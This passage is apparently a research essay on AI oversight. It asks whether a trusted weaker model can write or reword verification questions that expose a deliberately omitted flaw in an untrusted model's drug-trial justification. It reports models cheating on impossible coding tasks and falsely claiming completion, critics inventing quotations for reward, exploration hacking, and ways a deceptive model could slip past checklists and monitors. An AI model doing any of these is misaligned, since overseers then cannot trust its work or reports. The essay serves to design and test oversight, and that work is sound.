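The trusted model would read the justification and the source material, here the trial file, and write perhaps ten questions. A person would answer them with the file open. The untrusted model would have to finish its justification before seeing the questions, so that it couldn't tailor its justification to them.

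The stronger model would keep some influence over the questions, because the trusted model reads its justification. If the justification has two pages on death rates and half a sentence on the run-in, the trusted model will probably write questions about death rates. The overseers could have the trusted model write half of its questions from the trial file alone, before it reads the justification. Nobody seems to have tested how much that would help.

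### A strong author with no reason to ask

An untrusted strong model that dropped the 25 patients on purpose can identify the question that would expose the omission, but it has every reason to leave that question out. A trusted weaker model that produces the question only one time in five is therefore a better choice to write the questions.

Honest mistakes are different. GPT-4, which wasn't hiding anything, wrote at least one useful checking question about each of its 12 wrong answers. So the better author depends on how many flaws are deliberate. Let d be that share, s the chance that an honest strong model asks the question that exposes its own mistake, and w the chance that the trusted model asks the exposing question. If a deceptive model never exposes itself, the trusted model finds more flaws overall when

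w > (1 − d)s

With invented values of s = 0.6 and w = 0.2, the trusted model's questions catch more flaws only if more than two thirds of the flaws are deliberate. That is a demanding condition, but the total counts all flaws equally. The strong model's questions catch none of the deliberate flaws, which are the main reason for distrusting it. Overseers can also use questions from both models if the human checkers have time to answer them.

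Developers could try rewarding the strong model for writing questions that expose its own errors. But training can only reinforce what a model sometimes tries, and a deceptive model might never write such a question. This is a form of *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids certain options during training so that training can't reward them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to exploration hacking among the things debate still needs.

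The argument about unwilling authors rests on reasoning alone. No published experiment seems to have compared a weak model's questions with those of a strong model trying to hide a flaw.

### An experiment in which checking did harm

One objection is that a model can't ask about a flaw it can't see. An informal 2026 experiment gives some idea of what happens when a weaker model chooses what to check. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and prepared 106 questions that required combining several facts. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one side's economy relative to its rival's.

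Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could read the description. The judge, which could not read it, was either another copy of the 70B model or a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. After reading the debate, the judge could ask an oracle whether the description supported particular assertions the debaters had made. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

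The table shows the share of debates won by the dishonest side. Each question produced three debates, so every figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few queries than with none. For the 70B judge, a single query raised wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 28, which is very unlikely to be chance. The rise in the 8B judge's error rate from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance, but the rise to 26.1% probably isn't. The perfect score with 20 queries is weak evidence, because a judge with a 1.9% error rate would get 39 debates in a row right almost half the time.

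The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them. About 60% of these new errors by the 70B judge began when it asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle said the statement was false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The oracle's instructions called for the reply "not addressed", but it replied "no". Separate questions about the payment and the dispute would probably have avoided the confusion.

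About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors had another cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took the confirmation as support for the dishonest debater's conclusion. In the drug trial, the question "Is 35 of 175 a lower rate than 60 of 200?" could have the same effect.

This is one informal study, and its oracle was a third copy of Llama 3.3 70B. A person might have handled the "without dispute" query better. The judge also gave the verdict, so some of the harm came from poor inference rather than poor questions. If a trusted model only wrote the questions, someone else would have to draw the conclusion.

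The experimenter attributes the oracle's false denials mainly to the experimental design, and hopes that stronger models will choose more relevant queries. But people also put too much trust in facts that are true but irrelevant. The set-up was also easier than the drug trial in one respect, because an honest debater could point out what the dishonest one had left out. Without that help, a judge that can only ask about assertions from the debate cannot ask about an omission.

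### When the weaker model questions the strong one

In earlier experiments, the weaker model questioned the strong model directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini Pro 1.5 as a "consultant" that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. A judge model, usually a weaker one, asked it questions and then chose an answer. Judges were more accurate when they watched two models debate instead.

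Kenton and colleagues also found that when the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, the judges were usually right if the consultant was right and did badly if it was wrong. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so the extra questions apparently achieved little. The researchers didn't test debates in which the judge asks questions, because an earlier study had found these no better than ordinary debates.

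*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measured how much better a model scores with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. This advantage was smaller when the judge could question the model than when the judge only read its argument or decided alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself makes the judge easier to manipulate. They tested only 100 school mathematics questions and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. Some later work, such as *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives the judge a critic that decides independently whether to agree with the answer.

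In all these experiments, the model being checked answered the questions, so even a good question could get a misleading reply. This is a good reason to have a person with the source material answer the trusted model's questions, but it is weaker evidence about whether a weak model can write good questions.

### Finding the question that settles a problem

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only whether models can find the right question to ask. It gives them problems with one fact missing and a list of questions to choose from. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. The only question that settles this is how many eggs she had at the start.

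The logic problems were harder. They consisted of rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model had to choose which of her other traits to ask about. The best model, o1-preview, chose correctly 50% of the time. In Gemma 2, a family of small models, the 27-billion-parameter model chose correctly 29% of the time and the 2-billion-parameter model less than 1%. On school mathematics written as equations, o1-preview scored 98% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 74%.

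Li, Kim and Wang then looked only at the problems each model could solve once given the missing fact. On the logic problems, the models' accuracy at choosing the question hardly changed. A trusted model that gives good answers may therefore still write poor questions, and overseers would have to test the two abilities separately. A conventional search program chose the right question on 99.8% of the logic problems, so a program may write better questions than a language model where a justification is fully formal.

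Newer models have similar trouble when more than one fact is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right pair of facts more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20% of the time. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little.

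An unhelpful first question did not do much harm, however. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with ones in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information to solve the problem differed by no more than five percentage points. Models also often did better when they saw each answer before asking the next question than when they asked the same number of questions at once. This suggests that a trusted model should write one question at a time and read the person's answer before writing the next.

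Both tests were easier than real oversight in an important way, because the problems were visibly incomplete and nobody had disguised the gap. A flawed justification usually looks complete. The tests were stricter in another way, because they required the smallest possible set of questions, while an author of verification questions can include some unnecessary ones.

### Naming the flaw and noticing a gap

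A model that suspects a justification is wrong must still find the error before it can write a precise question about it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues tested how well models detect flawed solutions and how well they identify the errors. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. Llama 3.3 70B, the stronger judge in the debates about fictional continents, was the weakest model on several of the tasks.

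In the hardest task, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the faulty reasoning 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human experts. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the task may have been partly ambiguous. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when a justification has a plausible conclusion, because a question writer that agrees with the conclusion may not check the steps carefully.

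Omissions like the one in the drug trial seem especially hard for language models to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it, and checked whether the judges scored a faulty note below an otherwise identical correct one. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time, depending on their design, when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

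Rewording the judge's instructions and taking a majority vote didn't make the judge usefully better at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that models were poor at spotting text removed from a document but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap.

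Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note did help. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised a false alarm on 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Neither version worked when a fact omitted from one part of the note appeared in another.

The equivalent for the drug trial would be to list the 400 patients in the trial file and check whether each one appears in the analysis. That turns "is anybody missing?" into 400 simple questions. An ordinary program could answer them if the file is in good order. The list has to come from the file, because a list made from the justification would leave out the same 25 patients.

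People may be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors reviewing notes caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. The trusted model could therefore end every set of questions by asking the person whether anything seems missing, although that would only help if the person has time to look through the file.

### Turning every statement into a question

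The trusted model could also turn each statement in the justification into its own question, so that it wouldn't need to find the flaw itself. Automated fact-checkers already split texts into claims this way, and the splitting can be very accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 such claims, in which 409 were faithful to the original text and 3 further claims were missing. *VetScore* (2026) reports a check of 120 passages about animal health, which found mostly minor problems in the splitting of 11 passages and no omissions.

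The result of a fact-check can still depend on how a model splits the text. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used six methods to split the same AI-written biographies into claims. The average number of claims per biography that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the biographies' factuality scores changed with the method. In their example, the sentence is "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A splitter that extracts only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" leaves out the errors, so the checker can't catch them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that no later step in a fact-check can restore a detail that the extraction step missed.

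Splitting claims too little is also risky. *CREDENCE* describes claims with several parts, where strong evidence for the true parts can outweigh the evidence against a false one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error of leaving such a claim whole and accepting it because the evidence supports part of it. The "without dispute" query had a similar fault.

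But more questions can also distract the checker. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions made an AI checker less accurate, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and the checker's reasoning drifted towards them. The 8B judge made a similar mistake when it gave weight to true but irrelevant facts.

A trusted author should probably also attach the relevant page of the trial file to each question. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into parts raised an AI checker's score by about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when each part came with its own evidence. On another dataset, adding noisy sub-claims without matching evidence lowered the score by about 0.07. People who can search the file themselves may depend less on attached evidence than AI checkers do.

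These studies suggest that models can be good at asking about what a text states. But the drug-trial justification might contain only true statements, so even a perfect splitter could produce nothing but questions whose correct answer is yes.

### More questions, fixed checklists and random checks

The simplest remedy for a weak author is to let it ask more questions, which helps when each question has some chance of exposing a flaw. Suppose that for half of all flaws each question has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, and that for the other half the author doesn't understand the subject well enough to ask about it. Ten independent questions would expose 89% of the first half, or about 45% of all flaws, and a hundred would expose only about half of all flaws.

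In the drug trial, if the question writer never considers whether the run-in applied to both groups, its questions will keep covering death rates and dosage. Each yes may also make the overseers more confident, as happened when people researched GPT-4's wrong answers. The 70B judge's results also suggest that a few questions can do harm, since one query made it perform worse and it needed more than five to recover.

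A checklist fixed in advance doesn't depend on the weaker model having the right idea at the right moment. Experts could write items that apply to every drug trial, and the trusted model would only fit them to the case. One item might be:

> How many patients entered each group, and how many of them does the analysis count?

The answer would be 200 and 175 for the treated group, and 200 and 200 for the controls, which would lead a checker to ask what happened to the other 25 patients. This is the simplest way to catch the flaw in the example, and it works because leaving patients out is a familiar kind of error.

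Like a template, a checklist misses flaws that its writers didn't foresee, and an untrusted model that knows the list can work around it. Besides dropping the 25 treated patients who died, the model could drop 25 controls who survived. Both groups would then go from 200 to 175 and look balanced, but the death rate among the controls would rise to 60 in 175, or 34%, making the drug look even better than before. An item asking whether the same exclusion rule applied to both groups would catch this. It would not catch a model that tried a dozen rules, applied each to both groups, and reported only the one that favoured the drug, because the flaw would lie in the eleven unreported analyses.

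Overseers could also give every step of the justification some chance of being checked, either by asking about all of them or by picking steps at random. The trusted model then doesn't choose which steps to check, so it can't overlook one through ignorance. If one of a hundred steps is wrong, checking 40 at random has a 40% chance of including it. The person still has to recognise the error, and the question still has to ask about the right aspect of the step. For example, "Did the analysis apply a 30-day run-in?" would get a yes even if the run-in was the error.

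Random checks of the steps in a justification can't reveal a step that was left out. The overseers could instead sample from the source, for example by picking 40 of the 400 patients who entered the trial at random and asking whether the analysis includes each one and, if not, why. If 25 patients were missing, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. The person could then look up why that patient is missing and whether the analysis treated similar controls the same way.

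This needs no insight from the trusted model, but it needs a complete list of patients that the untrusted model can't alter. It also wouldn't reveal the search through a dozen exclusion rules, because the patient list doesn't include the discarded analyses. A long proof or a large computer program usually has no independent list of everything it should contain, so the overseers would have nothing to sample from.

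## How far the weaker model can be relied on

When overseers have no list to sample from, as with a long proof, they have to rely on the trusted model's judgement about what to ask. Even if it only rewrites questions, they rely on it to be honest and competent, and not to adopt the slant of the text it reads.

### Honesty

The main reason for trusting a weak model is that it fails tests of the knowledge and planning that a sustained deception would need. But a model needs no long-term plan to drop "only" from a question, and weak models can lie in short exchanges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) had language models play Mafia, a party game in which one player secretly works against the others. In one game, every player was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model. When another player pressed the secret opponent with a question, the opponent replied that it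 felt like a setup.

The player in that game had instructions to deceive. A trusted model would need its own motive, and it would have to recognise which of thousands of questions was worth spoiling. A model too weak to find the flaw in a justification would struggle to do that unless the untrusted model marked the question for it. A weak model is therefore unlikely to sabotage questions deliberately, though it remains possible. This conclusion rests on reasoning alone, since nobody seems to have tested for sabotage by a weak rewriter.

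Overseers can also watch how a model behaves. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. They doubt that methods tested on such models will still work on models beyond human level. This doubt matters less for a trusted model, whose abilities stay within the range where the methods work.

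A model without a hidden plan can still misreport its work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those are strong models facing tasks with no honest solution, but a rewriter is in a similar position when it can't restate a tangled question faithfully. It might write a bad paraphrase and report that the meaning is unchanged. Overseers can reduce this risk by letting the rewriter give up on a question.

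### Competence

Engels and colleagues give the most direct estimates of how well oversight works as the gap between the weaker and stronger models widens. They had language models play four games against each other and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. If one model's general rating is 400 points higher than another's, people would prefer its answer about ten times out of eleven.

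| Game | Aim of the stronger side | Aim of the weaker side | Estimated success of the weaker side at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among the other players | Vote the hidden player out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, with one debater on each side | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a working program | Notice it | 10.0% |
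| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above 50%. All four figures already assume the best possible number of intermediate steps. In each step, a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps worked 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

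The estimates come from lines fitted to the results, and at least one looks pessimistic. In the Backdoor Code games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers did better mainly because their programs worked more often. When a backdoor worked, guards were no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it. The models had also been told to deceive, and no game involved rewriting a question.

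In their estimates, Engels and colleagues assume that each task has a minimum ability, below which a model can't do it at all, and a ceiling, above which extra ability adds nothing. Small models are probably close to the ceiling for rewriting a plain two-sentence question in English, so a widening gap between the trusted and untrusted models should do little harm there. The untrusted model could still make rewriting harder by writing dense, technical questions, which is a reason to limit their length and vocabulary. Small models are far from the ceiling for writing good questions about a long proof, so a wider gap there probably means that more flaws aren't covered by any question.

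*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports the second half of that argument. In the study, 15 models checked one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weak models made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The error in the drug trial resembles those of the strong models, because everything after the one-sided exclusion is correct.

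Zhou and colleagues found little difference between using GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model to verify answers from strong models, because both caught fewer errors in such answers. Replacing one trusted model with a slightly better one may therefore gain little.

The gap is already wide on some tasks. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. Five small open models from 2024 averaged 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The newer models are also much larger, so the gap doesn't measure two years' progress alone. On a dataset about the safety of responses, the averages were closer, at 71% and 65%. But overseers who keep using a 2024 model because it passed their tests for trust should expect the gap to grow with each new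 generation of strong models.

A much weaker model can still be useful. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from two years of a mathematics competition criticised the work of one that solved 71.67%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%, a gain equivalent to two of the 60 problems. However, the stronger model was trying to use the criticism, whereas an untrusted model might try to evade it.

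Models sometimes seem incompetent at a task because they lack instructions. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models whether an AI assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models scored only 58.9% on average, where guessing would give 50%. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, they scored 83.8%. More capable models showed no clear advantage, although nine models are too few to detect a modest one. These results support giving the trusted model a checklist, at least for flaws that somebody has foreseen.

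### Independence from the text it reads

The untrusted text could contain material aimed at the trusted model that reads it. A subtler risk is that the model accepts the text's account. If it treats the run-in as routine, it may leave the run-in out of a paraphrase or write no question about it.

AI verifiers seem to lean towards acceptance. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, most verifiers accepted well over 70% of correct answers, and this rate approached 100% as the models giving the answers became stronger. But Qwen2.5-72B also accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong maths answers. This doesn't prove that the written reasoning led to the mistaken acceptances, because Qwen2.5-72B may have been unable to solve the problems itself. A better test would present a verifier with the same wrong answer with and without the reasoning.

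Evidence on wording is more reassuring. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models how pairs of sentences were related and compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people. The majority's accuracy was 72.0% with the original instructions, 72.5% when they were reworded, and 72.9% when the order of the answer labels was reversed. These averages could hide larger changes on individual items, and the test did not include slanted wording. In a separate test, all nine models somewhat favoured whichever response came first, despite instructions not to. Telling a rewriting model to ignore presentation may therefore only partly work.

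The untrusted model is somewhat less likely to mislead a rewriter than a judge, because a rewriter doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true. A rewriter that would judge the drug effective can still copy "treated group only" correctly. A model that writes its own questions is more vulnerable than a rewriter, since its view of the claim affects which questions it writes. No published experiment seems to have measured how much either one adopts the untrusted model's framing.

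### When models miss the same flaws

The trusted model may also overlook the same things as the model it checks, even if nothing steers it, because developers train most language models on similar data and in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

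The effect on a panel can be large. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics gives their equivalent number of independent votes as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The judgments of the nine models in Kohli's study were correlated (r = 0.391), so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; for independent judges, the expected number would be less than one. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

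A weak trusted model may share fewer errors with a strong model than another strong model would. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. However, a small model's objections are much less informative, because it disagrees with many more correct answers. Taken at face value, their averages imply that a small model would be right on about 57% of the items a frontier model gets wrong, compared with about 52% for a second frontier model. But the small model would also disagree with about a third of the frontier model's correct answers, compared with about 6% for the second frontier model.

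If the untrusted model introduces a flaw deliberately, the danger is that the trusted model and the human checkers both overlook it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A trusted model that learned from human writing and human ratings could easily miss some of those errors too.

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about how evidence is combined. Suppose ten research papers each find that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. This would be very reassuring if the papers were independent, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, they all fail together. The overall conclusion can then be badly overconfident even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. An AI agent could simplify the task by selecting a few key papers, but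 the conclusion would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

Human answers to verification questions raise the same problem. Suppose a trusted model writes 40 questions and none of the answers reveals a flaw. If errors across the questions have a correlation of 0.2, the 40 answers are worth only four or five independent ones under the formula. The 0.2 is an assumption. It is roughly the correlation Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges built from small models, but nobody has measured the correlation for verification questions.

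Even the average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues constructed a case in which judges sensitive to the order of the responses erred together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable. Overseers therefore need to know both how often the models agree and which flaws they miss together.

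### Whether several weak models help

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) make the best case for combining weak models. They had Llama 3.3 70B produce many answers to each problem and used a group of verifiers, none much larger than 70 billion parameters, to choose one. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 86.7% for o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

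The results depended heavily on knowing which verifiers were reliable. With correct answers available for the whole test set, weighting the verifiers by reliability did up to 11.2 percentage points better than a simple average. With correct answers for only 1% of it, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. The method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose addresses this by estimating each verifier's reliability largely from how the verifiers agree with one another. It assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given the true answer, which the studies of correlated errors contradict, but it still worked well on their tasks. However, Llama's answers were not designed to fool the verifiers, and an untrusted model might look for errors the verifiers share.

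In other studies, voting helped much less. Kohli's nine-model panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on one dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since the three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies.

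When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the accuracy of the majority vote rose slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of only the best three frontier models was more accurate, at 93.3%.

Models that write questions don't need to vote, however, because their questions can be pooled. If five trusted models each write ten questions, the person will find a flaw if any one of the fifty exposes it and they answer that question correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, far more than the majority vote got right. Some of those single right answers must have been lucky guesses, so the figure overstates what the models knew, but it still suggests that pooling questions would miss fewer flaws than voting on them. Answering all fifty would take the person more time, and many of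 the questions would probably be near-duplicates.

Overseers could use a similar rule for paraphrases and send one back if any of several trusted models flags a change in meaning. This catches more mistakes but also rejects more good paraphrases. If five models each wrongly flag 5% of good paraphrases, and do so independently, the rule would reject about 23% of good paraphrases.

### Tests an overseer can run

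The most useful test is to plant flaws, so that the correct answers are known. Old trials with planted errors can show how often people misread a template, and overseers could also run the whole procedure on those trials. For each flaw that gets through, they would record whether nobody asked about it, rewriting removed it from the question, or the person answered wrongly. These failures need different remedies, and a single overall score would not distinguish them.

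*JuryProbe* (2026) gives panels of AI fact-checkers corrupted claims to find where the models accept the same errors, then sends risky acceptances to be checked against source material. Overseers could likewise have a person read the whole trial file whenever a case resembles those their trusted models tend to miss together. Hossain and colleagues needed about 100 examples with trusted answers to choose between ways of combining votes, and Kohli's estimate of the number of independent votes settled after about 200, but rare flaws would need many more examples.

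The planted flaws have to be hard enough to find. If a weak model writes them, the results will look too good, as Zhou and colleagues' results would have if they had tested Qwen2.5-72B only on Llama 3.1 8B's errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest telling an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. The strongest available model could probably write the subtlest flaws, but if it is untrusted it might deliberately write easy ones, so experts should write some of the flaws.

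A test set can contain a hidden clue to the answers. Xu had two frontier models review an early version of his test, and they approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical check showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a model could score well without understanding the task. Correcting this invalidated three of his findings. Similarly, if every planted flaw in the drug trials involved removing treated patients, a trusted model could do well by always asking about the treated group.

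Overseers should also compare the trusted model's questions with questions written by experts. The model and the experts would each write ten questions about the same flawed analyses, and human checkers would answer them without knowing who wrote which. If the experts' questions exposed 50% of the flaws and the model's exposed 30%, about 90 flaws for each set would usually be enough to show the difference. Without this comparison, overseers couldn't tell whether the model scored 30% because it writes poor questions or because the flaws are very hard to find.

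Overseers can test whether the untrusted text steers the trusted model by varying what the model reads. They could put the same question into a neutral justification and a persuasive one, have the model rewrite the question each time, and check whether it drops more conditions from the question in the persuasive version. If so, the rewriter should see the question alone. If the trusted model writes the questions itself, they could compare the flaws it asks about after reading only the trial file with those it asks about after also reading the justification.

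A model that is shown less can miss problems in the rest of the material. In another of Xu's experiments, monitors compared two runs of the same request to see whether another customer's data had affected the reply. Monitors that looked only at the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. Like the monitors that looked only at the requested item, a rewriter that sees only the drug-trial question can't notice that the treated group began with 200 patients.

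## Letting a strong critic choose the target and a trusted model word the question

A strong critic that reads the whole trial file could detect the 25 missing patients even if a trusted rewriter couldn't. But developers reward a critic for finding faults, which could lead it to slant the question. In a mixed arrangement, the critic chooses what to ask about and the trusted model words the question. Nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement, so the argument for it relies on experiments with critics, most of which used AI judges, and on reasoning about wording.

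### How the arrangement would work

In these steps, the *defender* is the untrusted model whose justification is under check.

1. The defender submits its justification and can't change it afterwards.
2. The critic reads the justification and the source material. It names one step that it disputes, explains why, and lists the pages a person would need.
3. The trusted model reads the disputed step, the critic's explanation and those pages, and writes a neutral question.
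4. The critic and the defender may each object once that the question has changed the sense of the dispute. An objection has to describe a possible case in which the answer would hide a real flaw or suggest a false one.
5. A second copy of the trusted model decides whether the objection is right. If it is, the trusted model rewrites the question.
6. A person answers the question with the listed pages open, without seeing the critic's explanation or the objections.

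In the drug trial, the critic might dispute the comparison of death rates because the run-in removed early deaths from the treated group and none from the controls. The trusted model could then write:

> From which groups did the analysis leave out patients who died before day 30: treated, control, both or neither?

The trusted model needs the explanation in step 2. If the critic only pointed to the run-in, as in doubly-efficient debate, it couldn't convey that the rule applied to one group.

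The objections are meant to catch lost meaning. If the trusted model's question left out "only", as in the earlier paraphrase, the critic could object that a fair rule would also get a yes. The critic already knows what its question was meant to reveal, while a comparer would have to think of that case unaided. The defender, which has the opposite motive, would object if a lost word made sound work look flawed.

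### What the critic can still manipulate

Training a critic to win can teach it to manipulate its readers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged whether each final answer was right, and the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. In early runs without a length limit, the critic's output grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem.

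The critic was useful with limits of up to 150 words. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic, and the solver's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But the critic also objected to ambiguities in the problems' wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Telling it to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because attacking them earned more reward.

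In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the critic wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They worry that a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

A trusted model between the critic and the person would remove the critic's capital letters and insistence. The critic might also be able to write longer explanations, since no person would have to read them. But the trusted model would then be reading the kind of text that fooled a weak judge. An ordinary program could protect it from invented quotations by checking that each quotation appears in the justification or the trial file.

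A program can't tell whether the critic has picked a trivial point. To limit trivial choices, overseers could make the critic state beforehand which answer would count against the justification and how that answer would change the conclusion. The trusted model would still have to judge whether the critic's claim was reasonable.

### What the defender can do with an ambiguous step

The defender can manipulate the check earlier, by writing an ambiguous step. OpenAI researchers ran into this in 2019, in experiments that used people in place of AI models. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates about tricky physics problems in which one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

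Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice were unevenly dense. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

The researchers then had debaters break their arguments into short claims and focus on one at a time. This exposed a problem with ambiguity, because debaters often couldn't define a concept precisely in 250 characters. One dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, it doesn't displace more water. The debater could use whichever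 meaning suited the claim under attack.

Neutral wording wouldn't fix this. "Does the iceberg's displacement increase?" is a plain question, and it is just as ambiguous as the original claim.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was *cross-examination*. A debater could question a copy of the opponent taken from earlier in the debate, so the copy didn't know which claim was now in dispute. If the copy stuck to one meaning, one of the claims became false. If it gave inconsistent answers, the honest debater could show them to the judge. Since nobody can copy a person, the human debaters approximated this by going back and replaying the debate when an answer seemed to have shifted. The researchers thought the method looked promising in several practical examples.

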